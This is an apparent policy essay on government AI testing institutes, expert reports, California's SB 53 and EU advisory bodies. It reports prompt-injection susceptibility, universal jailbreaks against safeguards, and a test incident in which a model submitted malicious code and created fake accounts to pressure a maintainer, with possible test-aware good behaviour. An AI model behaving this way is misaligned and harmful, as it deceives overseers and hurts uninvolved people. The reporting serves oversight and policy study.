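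CAISI has also evaluated Chinese models, for which it didn't need the developers' agreement. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so CAISI could run them on its own computers. In September 2025 it reported that AI agents built on one DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were reading. CAISI could publish this without worrying about losing future access, but it had no early access and no channel for getting the weakness fixed.

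Some of the work produces tests rather than findings about one company. On 28 October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose chemistry as the subject and supplied knowledge of the risks, while Scale knew how to build a good test. The answers could help either a legitimate chemist or a poisoner. Scale keeps the questions secret so that developers cannot train their models on them.

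Scale ran about 30 advanced models on the questions. They typically answered about half correctly, and the best answered about two thirds correctly. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it usually answered. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The results are a useful warning to all developers, but none of them is required to act on it.

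### The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute also dates from 2023 and is part of the government, but it has no statutory basis. In late 2024 ministers said they would legislate to make it an independent body, but *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that the UK still had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced models. The committee wrote that the institute "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to models before release.

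The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan. It also has about eight times the budget of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is $10 million a year, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

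The institute's publications include software that other testers can use, studies of particular models and figures on how fast models improve. In May 2026 it reported that the cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled in length every five months since late 2024, as Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). At that rate, tasks become about five times longer in a year (2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3). The newest models were well ahead of the trend.

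Such a figure has been useful to ministers, who would otherwise have had to rely on the companies' own estimates, though it does not require any developer to act. Narayan cited it to show Parliament how quickly the models were advancing, before he turned to the summer's incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended.

### From a finding to a fix

Most fixes stay private because developers rarely disclose that their safeguards failed. But in September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of what the institutes had found, and OpenAI published another case in 2026.

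The fastest fix was to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for a user on a computer and on websites. CAISI's engineers got an early look at it in July 2025 and then tested the released version. They found two security flaws. At first they thought other protections made the flaws harmless, but then found that a skilled attacker could, in some circumstances, take control of the computer the agent was using and act as the user on websites where the user was logged in. Their attack worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that the company fixed the flaws within one business day. It does not mention a retest by CAISI.

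This is an unusually clear example of what testing by a government institute can add. CAISI, which had experts in ordinary computer security as well as in AI, found flaws that OpenAI had missed in its own tests. But the fix was cheap and delayed nothing, so OpenAI had strong reason to make it whoever had found the flaws.

Anthropic's case required more work. Both institutes repeatedly tested the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build biological and similar weapons. They found a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions. Anthropic concluded that blocking this method would not be enough and changed the design of its safeguards. The institutes continued to test later versions, which provided an outside check, but Anthropic did not publish a before-and-after result for that weakness.

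In the third case, in spring 2026, the UK institute tested the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from assisting with cyberattacks. Its experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not confirm that the final version worked because the copy it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI disclosed this in the model's system card, the company's published report on safety tests, and released the model without that confirmation.

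| What the institute tested | What it found | What the developer changed | Did a retest confirm the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent (CAISI, 2025) | Two flaws that could let an attacker take over the agent's computer | OpenAI fixed both within one business day | OpenAI reported none |
| Claude's filters against weapons questions (both institutes, 2024–25) | A universal jailbreak | Anthropic redesigned its safeguards | The institutes tested later versions; Anthropic published no result for this fix |
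| GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards (UK, 2026) | A universal jailbreak, after six hours' work | OpenAI updated its safeguards several times | No, the institute received a wrongly configured version |

All three accounts come mainly from the developers, who chose which findings to describe. If an institute reported a weakness and the company ignored it, neither would be likely to disclose that.

The UK institute has published some independent evidence that safeguards have improved. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than seven hours in the second, roughly 40 times as long. The report didn't name the models. The institute had also found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. Developers were also working on safeguards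 independently, so the institute cannot take credit for the whole improvement. Still, fewer attackers will succeed when a jailbreak takes hours instead of minutes, and repeated expert attacks are an obvious way to make safeguards harder to break.

### The July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute's own testing went wrong in July 2026, while it was examining how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could carry out cyberattacks. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project run by someone unconnected to the institute, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No harm resulted, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

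Anthropic published its own assessment that October, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*. During the test, the model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off. Each choice is defensible by itself, because testers remove safeguards to learn what a model can do, and an agent without internet access cannot do much of what real attackers do. Together, they let a capable model with few restraints reach strangers. Anthropic did not blame the setup alone, and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

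The institute replayed the scenario to find out why the model had attacked. The model might have mistaken the target for part of the exercise, so the institute told it that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The model attacked just as often. When the institute asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful, so a tester who had only questioned it about its values would have missed the problem.

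Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. They also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. Anthropic may have made the models more honest, or the models may have become better at recognising a test and behaving well during it. The same doubt applies to any retest of a model's behaviour, including one that appears to confirm a fix.

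Both parties published details that embarrassed them, though no law required them to. The government had already mentioned the institute's incident to Parliament on 7 September, along with those at OpenAI and Anthropic. The public got a fuller account of this failure than of most such failures, but waited about three months for it.

The institute now has a weaker case for demanding riskier access. A developer can reasonably ask how testers will contain a model supplied without safeguards. A public body with legal powers would face the same question, because the power to demand a model does not improve its ability to keep that model off the internet. The maintainer of the software project had not consented to the testing.

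### Late, limited or refused access

In April 2024 *Politico* reported that most of the leading developers had not yet given the British institute access to their models before release, although ministers believed the developers had agreed to do so at a summit five months earlier. Access has improved a great deal since then, but it still depends on the developer's timetable. In their joint report on o1, the American and British institutes warned that they had tested the model with limited time and resources.

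An institute might discover that the hospital model can attack hospitals if it has six weeks to test it, but could miss this in five days. A company racing its competitors is more likely to offer five days. The institute then has to choose between publishing the results of a weak test, which the developer can cite as evidence of outside scrutiny, and declining to test.

British access to models may also depend on the US government. In October 2026 Narayan confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The British government did not explain what that work involved. But nearly all the developers concerned are American, and since June the US government has also wanted early access to some of their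 models.

### Results the public never sees

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, created a second route for testing in the United States, which developers join voluntarily. Security officials write a secret test of hacking ability. If a model scores above a secret threshold, the government asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before anyone else gets the model, including "trusted partners" such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

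The order gives the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA) rather than CAISI. The NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the standards. The government already funds these centres, so they would not need developers' money, and they have secure buildings and expert staff. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

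The administration finalized the tests at the start of August, days after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. A White House official gave no details of what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework was still not public on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month. But the White House's cyber office later declined to produce key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

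Officials have good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since a developer that had seen the questions could train a model to do badly on them. Their reasons for not telling the public who takes part, or what happens after a bad result, are less clear.

In June, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. As of November, CAISI was still not publishing its research and had no permanent director. One director had lasted only days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. DualChem came out during that period, but Scale released it, not CAISI.

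Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money and attention. Both could be right. A well-funded institute whose findings stay inside the White House would help the president make decisions and help developers fix their models, but customers and foreign governments would learn nothing.

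### No power to delay a release

Suppose the institute finds on a Friday that the hospital model, due for release on Monday, can shut down an intensive care unit. The testers can call the developer, warn ministers and the hospitals, and perhaps publish their findings, but they cannot make the developer delay the release.

Ministers cannot do much more. In October Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". A developer that believes it can control the risks may go ahead even if the government disagrees. The Commons committee identified this gap, noting that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will act when its assessment differs from the public one.

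Nobody outside the companies and institutes knows how often they disagree in this way. In the published cases, the developer accepted the finding and made changes, but it could repair those weaknesses without giving up the product. A finding that no patch will fix is a harder case, because the only safe response is to hold back a model that was very expensive to train.

### Proposals to make testing compulsory

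Neither institute has gained the power to compel developers since the summer of 2026, but politicians in both countries have proposed creating such a power.

The British government made the most concrete attempt to make testing compulsory when it tabled an amendment on 19 October to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion article critical of the plan, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and sanction those that refuse. The law could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that further legislation and a consultation with industry are needed,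 so the powers will take time to arrive even if Parliament passes the clause.

The clause covers AI through the services that depend on it. It would fit the hospital example well if a hospital had bought the model, but less well if criminals were using a model that no British hospital had ever used. The Commons committee, reporting on 18 November, wanted something broader. The ten gaps it identified include the lack of legal powers to obtain models, verify developers' claims independently and halt deployment. It also wants controls on how companies use their models internally before release. Peers had already called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, according to *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026).

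US Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the Trump administration in October to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing. They also wanted agencies to test more rigorously whether models can escape the closed environments developers run them in, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026).

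The most detailed proposal from a developer came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His proposed legislation would require leading developers to assess their risks, submit to outside tests and allow evaluators on their premises. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his proposal would let the government block training that it considered too risky. A company that built a much stronger model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

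His plan covers the internal use of a model before its public release, which present agreements largely miss. CAISI's evaluations take place around the release, but a company can use a model internally for months before that, including to do AI research. An evaluator on the premises could see what the model does during that time. A waiting period would give testers a fixed amount of time, which they now have to negotiate for each model.

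The argument for binding powers is strongest for developers that do not want to cooperate. When testing requires consent, careless developers can decline, so the companies tested tend to be those that least need watching. Companies that cooperate also face delays and bad publicity that their rivals avoid. Requiring every developer to take the same test would remove this disadvantage.

### What compulsion might cost

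David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Large developers could welcome expensive tests because smaller competitors cannot afford them. An assessment that costs $10 million would take 0.05% of a company's revenue if that revenue is $20 billion, but 20% if it is $50 million.

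A threshold would meet much of this objection. Under the EU's law, the most demanding duties apply only to models with systemic risk, and few small companies train those. It would also be odd for a market leader to want the waiting period, because it would hold back whichever company had the strongest model and give the others time to catch up. Amodei may expect the final law to look different, and his company would certainly have a say in its wording. But a self-interested proposal can still be good, and British MPs who do not run AI companies have asked for several of the same powers.

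I find the effect on cooperation more worrying. Anthropic's staff talked to the government testers every day and gave them documents that would help anyone trying to defeat its safeguards. They could do so because the company responded to bad findings by fixing the problem. If a bad finding could lead to a fine or a blocked release, the company's lawyers would want to read each document first. A law can require a developer to hand over a model, but it is hard to write one that requires engineers to say where they think the model is weakest.

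Britain also has no developer of its own building frontier general-purpose models, so a company that finds British rules too troublesome can release its model elsewhere first. Smith cites GovAI research which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The UK had no compulsory testing at the time, so something else must have caused the delays there. But the higher EU figure suggests that stricter rules may delay or prevent some releases, and a hospital that gets a model late must also wait to use it to find security flaws.

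CAISI would struggle to use new powers. Compulsory tests of every leading model would need more staff than its $10 million a year can pay for, and a rushed official test might give a dangerous model the government's approval. OpenAI has itself asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

Lawmakers could protect some of the cooperation by keeping the testers separate from the officials who impose penalties. The UK institute could keep testing models and helping developers fix problems, while a regulator demanded access from companies that refused it and decided whether to delay a release. Developers would be somewhat more guarded than they are today, because they would know that a serious finding could reach the regulator. The Commons committee already wants ministers, who are accountable to Parliament, to decide what risk is acceptable, which would leave the institute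 to supply the evidence.

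## How expert reports enter laws and company policies

The testing institutes examine one model at a time, and much of what they find stays with the developer. Other advisers review the published research on AI as a whole and write a report that anyone can use. Such a report creates no duties, and its writers may have agreed not to recommend any, but lawmakers can still use its wording in a law.

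Expert reports enter laws and company policies partly because they settle what counts as known. Politicians can dismiss a risk as science fiction until a neutral body has assessed it. Once a respected panel has described the evidence, legislators can cite the panel and move on to what should be done. They can also reuse the report's definitions and wording, which experts have already debated, instead of writing their own.

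A published assessment also makes inaction harder to defend. When a UN panel released its first findings on AI in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN, 2026). The same may apply to companies. A Californian law on AI concerns "foreseeable and material" risks, and a developer could hardly call a risk unforeseeable if a well-known report had described it.

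Careful scientists list what they don't know in their reports, and opponents of a law can quote those passages. A government can also commission a report to put off a decision.

### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, the governments at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, asked for a shared assessment of the science. Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs who drafted the EU's Code of Practice, leads the assessment. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl), the latest edition, appeared in February 2026 and covers what general-purpose AI can do, which risks are emerging and how well developers can manage them.

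The British government commissioned the report, and the UK AI Security Institute houses its secretariat, according to IISD, a policy research institute. More than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated one member of an advisory panel, which comments on the drafts. The independent experts had full discretion over the content, as Bengio and colleagues explain, so a government can object to a sentence but cannot delete it.

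The report also "does not make specific policy recommendations", according to the page *International AI safety report 2026* from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. In practice, its findings are hard to separate from recommendations. IISD read the same edition as recommending a combination of several approaches to managing risk, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour and reporting incidents. That several safeguards work better than one is a scientific finding, but an official drafting a rule will treat it as advice. The official still has to decide who must use the safeguards and what happens to those who don't.

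The report makes no recommendations, so governments that disagree about regulation can all support it. This also makes its influence hard to measure, because there are no recommendations to check a country's policies against.

When California legislators considered a bill on advanced AI in September 2025, their staff quoted a list of risks from the 2025 edition, along with its "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt useless measures, while waiting for better evidence "could leave society unprepared". Both passages appeared in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis that members received before the hearing. They gave members background for judging the bill but created no duty for anyone.

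### The UN panel and the Geneva meeting

In a resolution of 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting of governments (ITU, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025). The panel supplies evidence, and governments discuss policy at the Dialogue. Each year the panel must present a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report.

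The UN chose the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. They serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. Bengio chairs this panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026), published on 1 July 2026, is much broader than the International AI Safety Report. It covers seven domains, including the economy, farming, human rights and child safety. The panel also described its own version of the evidence dilemma, in which clear proof of a danger may come only after the chance to prevent it has passed, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

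The first Dialogue opened in Geneva five days after publication. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that delegations came from 163 countries. The panel was to present its findings on the first day, but the programme was already fixed. The UN (2026) had announced its four themes in mid-June, after six months of consultations and more than 1,500 written submissions.

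The report is therefore very unlikely to have changed what governments said in Geneva. In their summary of the meeting, the co-chairs stressed unequal access to AI, human rights, children and international cooperation, all of which many delegations would have raised anyway. The second Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027 according to Fudan University, will be a better test of the report's influence, because governments will have had ten months to read the preliminary version.

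The UN scientific panel's definition of AI may be adopted more widely than its findings. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) traces official definitions back to 2019, when the OECD's version still referred to "human-defined objectives". Later versions mention people less, and Salvaggio argues that the panel's wording leaves out the humans who develop and train the models. Governments that copy this wording could repeat the omission in their policies.

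Lawmakers do copy definitions. California's law, for example, describes an AI model in terms very close to the OECD's current definition. The danger seems smaller for laws than for speeches and strategies. Both California and the EU define AI without mentioning its makers, but they define the developer or provider separately and place the duties on that party. Salvaggio also acknowledges that the panel, on page 38, names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm.

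### A model borrowed from climate science

Both reports follow the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has reviewed climate research for governments since 1988. The IPCC does no research of its own and does not prescribe policy. Its first assessment, in 1990, helped prepare the UN climate convention that governments adopted two years later.

Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, compares the AI reports with the IPCC's in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, but governments will only use an assessment that considers political realities. To address this, the IPCC has governments approve the summary of each report line by line. That is slow, but a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dispute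 it later. Experts decide the wording of the AI reports, which makes the reports faster to produce and more independent but gives governments less of a stake in them.

Speed is the main difficulty with borrowing the model. An IPCC assessment takes five to seven years, and the physics of the atmosphere stays the same in the meantime. The UN panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). If that continues, the growth between the date when the experts stop collecting evidence and the date when somebody reads the report is

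growth = 2^(months elapsed ÷ doubling time in months).

If the complexity of the tasks that models can handle doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of about 3.3 in a year. If it doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 8. A minister who opens an annual report just before the next one arrives may therefore be reading about models that could handle tasks a third to an eighth as complex as current models can. The true gap is larger, because writing and review also take months. On a six-year cycle like the IPCC's, the factor would be about 1,250 even at the slower rate.

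The International AI Safety Report had this problem with its first full edition. Writing stopped on 5 December 2024. Two weeks later OpenAI announced unexpectedly strong test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio had to add a note about them before the report came out in January. His team then published two short updates before the second edition.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI responds to events with thematic briefs. On 21 September 2026 it issued the first, about AI agents that had breached the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating them. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the incident combined three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel used "loss of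 control" to mean that people can no longer count on being able to steer an autonomous system, limit what it does or shut it down.

For a UN body, a few weeks is very fast. The panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version" so it would reach world leaders while they were in New York for the General Assembly. An annual report would not have covered the incident until 2027. Even so, the European Commission had sent its first formal requests for information four weeks before the brief appeared.

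A brief about one incident also supports fewer conclusions than a review of a whole field. The panel seems to have known this, because it separated what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents, and did not predict a severe loss of control.

### From a veto to a law in California

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut a model down completely, hire independent auditors and keep unreasonably dangerous models off the market. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted a law based on "empirical evidence and science".

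Newsom then asked academics and policy experts Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to lead a working group. The group published a draft in March 2025, collected comments, and released the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), in June. It took no position on any bill but set out eight principles in the spirit of "trust but verify". The group argued that because developers know their models best, the state should make them publish what they know and let outsiders check it.

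Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January, before the draft report existed. The bill originally dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, three weeks after the final report, he added requirements to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

The legislature took several sentences in the law's opening findings from the report, as the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows. One says, in the report's exact words, that policymakers can "simultaneously protect consumers, leverage industry expertise, and recognize leading safety practices". The legislature changed others. The working group had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as "key instruments to increase transparency", but the legislature left third-party evaluations out of its version.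 It also kept the group's claim that transparency advances public trust, but cut the words "as part of a trust-but-verify approach".

Legislative findings impose no duties, but here they match the provisions that do.

| What the working group recommended | What SB 53 provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, with a narrow definition at first | Developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; members of the public may report too | Adopted |
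| Clear protection for whistleblowers, perhaps including those who report dangers that break no law | Protects reports of catastrophic danger even if no law was broken, but only from employees who work on these risks | Altered |
| No reliance on training compute alone or on general measures of company size, and a way to change the measures | A threshold of 10^26 operations, plus annual revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties; a state agency recommends changes every year | Altered |
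| Evaluation by independent third parties, with legal protection for researchers who test models | Large developers disclose how far they use outside evaluators; they need not use any, and researchers get no new protection | Dropped, apart from the disclosure |

The legislature followed the advice to start with a narrow definition of reportable incidents, but it may have made the definition slightly too narrow. Suppose criminals use the hospital-hacking model to attack a hospital in Los Angeles, and three patients die. The developer would probably not have to report the attack. The law counts harm from a catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also counts deaths caused by loss of control of a model, but here the criminals were in control. Bommasani and colleagues wanted the state to review its definition regularly in light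 of the reports it received, but the state can't learn much from incidents that nobody has to report.

The whistleblower protections go beyond many existing ones, which cover only illegal conduct. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors. The working group had not insisted on covering them. It said that wider coverage would improve accountability but cost developers more, and the legislature chose the narrower coverage.

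SB 53's thresholds depart further from the report. Bommasani and colleagues warned that small companies can build influential and risky models, and gave DeepSeek as an example. They thought training compute worked best as a first filter for finding developers that deserved a closer look. SB 53 uses compute alone to decide which developers have the basic duties, and adds revenue, a measure of company size, for the rest. Its compute threshold is ten times the one in the EU's AI Act, so a model trained with 1.8 × 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities in Europe but falls outside California's law.

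To keep the thresholds current, an earlier version of the bill would have let the state's attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Now the Department of Technology may only recommend changes to the legislature, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider how early a developer can tell that the law applies, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. The working group had listed nearly the same criteria, and its advice led to the department's advisory role.

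### What else shaped SB 53

The working group was one of several influences. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also named SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, had already included the computing cluster, the whistleblower protections and the idea of written safety plans. The largest developers also provided a model by already publishing such plans voluntarily, and the legislature cited this practice as a reason to require them.

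Lobbying explains much of what disappeared. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, and Anthropic supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while the state's chamber of commerce and two technology associations demanded changes. The committee listed the later amendments as changes "to address opposition concerns". The amendments removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

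The report probably mattered most in getting Newsom to sign the bill. Wiener had wanted a safety law since 2024 and already had most of the text, but he needed the signature of a governor who had asked for better evidence. Vetoing a bill that carried out his own experts' advice would have been awkward for Newsom. The timing of Wiener's July additions fits this explanation. Independent evaluation was still dropped from the bill, although the experts had called third-party risk assessment "essential".

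SB 53 has itself become a model for legislation elsewhere. Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's.

### How advice becomes a company's own rule

Expert advice can also enter company policies through SB 53. A large developer must publish a safety framework and explain how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law does not set those standards, but the developer must comply with its published framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't.

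An expert body's recommendation can become binding on a company that chooses to adopt it. For example, if an expert body recommends that developers test their models on a replica of a hospital network before every release, developers are free to ignore it. But if a developer writes the test into its framework, and the law requires it to follow that framework, then it breaks the law if it skips the test to meet a launch date.

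The same rule gives companies a reason to promise little. A lawyer who reads the draft framework will prefer "we consider relevant tests" to "we run this test before every release", because nobody can prove a breach of the first. A developer can change its framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, so it cannot quietly abandon a promise. A penalty of $1 million will not matter much to a large developer, but a public finding that it broke its own safety rules might do it more harm.

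### Advice from Europe's ethics group

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies openly recommends policy, which the scientific panels avoid doing. It advises the European Commission on request or on its own initiative. On 16 November 2026 it published a joint statement with the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, another of the Commission's advisory bodies. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) reports that the Commission called the joint statement an unusual step.

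In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the two groups argue that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice" and make four recommendations to the Commission:

- Keep existing laws strong and enforce them, including the AI Act.
- Let low-risk uses of AI advance quickly, but require stronger testing and human oversight for uses that are dangerous, highly autonomous or hard to reverse.
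- Build up Europe's capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies and foreign actors that develop it.
- Develop a wider system for safety, in which people report incidents and learn from near misses.

The advice does not bind the Commission. The ethics group's published procedure has five stages, from the first request to "delivery and impact", and none of them is a formal reply. California's legislators copied text from their experts' report into a law, but the Commission could copy little of this text. The abstract sets no threshold or deadline, and its call for stronger testing does not specify which tests to use or who should run them.

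The Commission may still find parts of the statement useful. It has already asked for 38 more posts at the AI Office, and it can now cite its own advisers on the need for independent expertise. Their call not to weaken existing laws is less useful to the Commission, since it proposed the changes to the AI Act that took effect in July.

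## Work with industry, academia and civil society, and advisers' independence

Europe's ethics advisers want the EU to be able to evaluate AI without relying on the companies that build it. The EU currently relies heavily on those companies because hardly anyone else knows what an unreleased model can do. Academics and civil society groups have other knowledge that regulators need. Advisers' independence is a concern because those who know a developer best often work for it, sell it services or may want to later.

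### What each group knows and wants

Suppose the AI Office wants to know which tests the hospital-hacking model should have passed before its release. The provider can describe how earlier versions behaved in its own tests and which safeguards it tried and dropped. Regulators rarely see this information. *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, lists the belief that regulators can see frontier development as one of the flawed premises of current AI governance.

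An academic can judge whether the provider's test measures what it is supposed to, and can criticise it in print without losing a customer. An organisation of kidney patients knows what happens to people on dialysis when a hospital's computers are down for a week, which the provider and the academic have probably not thought much about.

Advisers also get something in return. A provider learns early what the regulator is considering, and can argue for tests that its model already passes. Academics gain influence and sometimes data they can publish. Civil society groups get a hearing without paying for lobbyists, and can show their donors that they are being heard. None of this makes their advice bad, but the regulator should know about it when deciding how far to trust them.

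The NYU paper also rejects the idea that the private sector has a single set of interests. A start-up that sells a hospital chatbot built on someone else's model wants more documentation from the model's provider, which would usually prefer to supply less. An advisory body's "industry" seats may go to either kind of company.

### Who sits on the Advisory Forum

The Advisory Forum is the EU's formal meeting place for these groups. It has 174 appointed members and five permanent ones, according to the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA, 2026). The Commission accepted fewer than one in four applicants.

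Article 67 of the AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Forum's membership to balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, among the commercial ones, small and larger companies. It sets no percentages, so people can argue about whether the Commission got the balance right.

ECNL, a European organisation that defends the rights of civil society groups and has a seat on the Forum, thinks it did not. Its *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts 36 members that represent registered non-profits, about a fifth of the total. This is a rough measure of the public-interest side, because universities are also non-commercial and a trade association can register as a non-profit while speaking for companies. Still, if the Forum decided by a simple majority of its appointed members, those 36 would need 52 others to pass a motion.

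Membership is also unpaid, according to CADE's *European Commission opens applications for AI Act Advisory Forum*. A large company can send someone whose job is to follow EU policy, while a small charity has to take the time from its other work. The charity may therefore hold a seat but write much less of the Forum's advice.

### A late start

Applications to join the Forum closed in September 2025, and the Commission announced the members in June 2026. In a letter of 29 April 2026 to Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, ECNL (2026) and other groups complained that they had asked several times when the Forum would start and had not received enough information.

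While the Forum was delayed, the EU was preparing guidelines on prohibited and high-risk AI and amending the AI Act itself. EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* objected that the amendments had been discussed in "Reality Checks" with a small group drawn mostly from industry. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, has an obvious interest in the matter, but the dates support its complaint. The Forum first met on 19 June 2026 and the amendments took effect in July, so it could hardly have influenced them.

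The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that the Forum did not adopt rules of procedure or elect its two co-chairs until 16 November. One co-chair, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, represents non-commercial views. The other, Catarina Santos Nunes, represents commercial views and is chief operating officer of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells predictive analytics.

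This arrangement gives the non-commercial side half of the leadership, regardless of its share of the seats. The commercial co-chair also does not come from one of the large model developers, whose interests often differ from those of a company like Starkdata.

### Who sets the Forum's agenda

At the November meeting, the AI Office presented possible subjects for advice. Members split into small groups to discuss either AI companions (chatbots that people treat as friends or partners) or AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). They also discussed the Forum's future work, and each group reported its conclusions to the full meeting.

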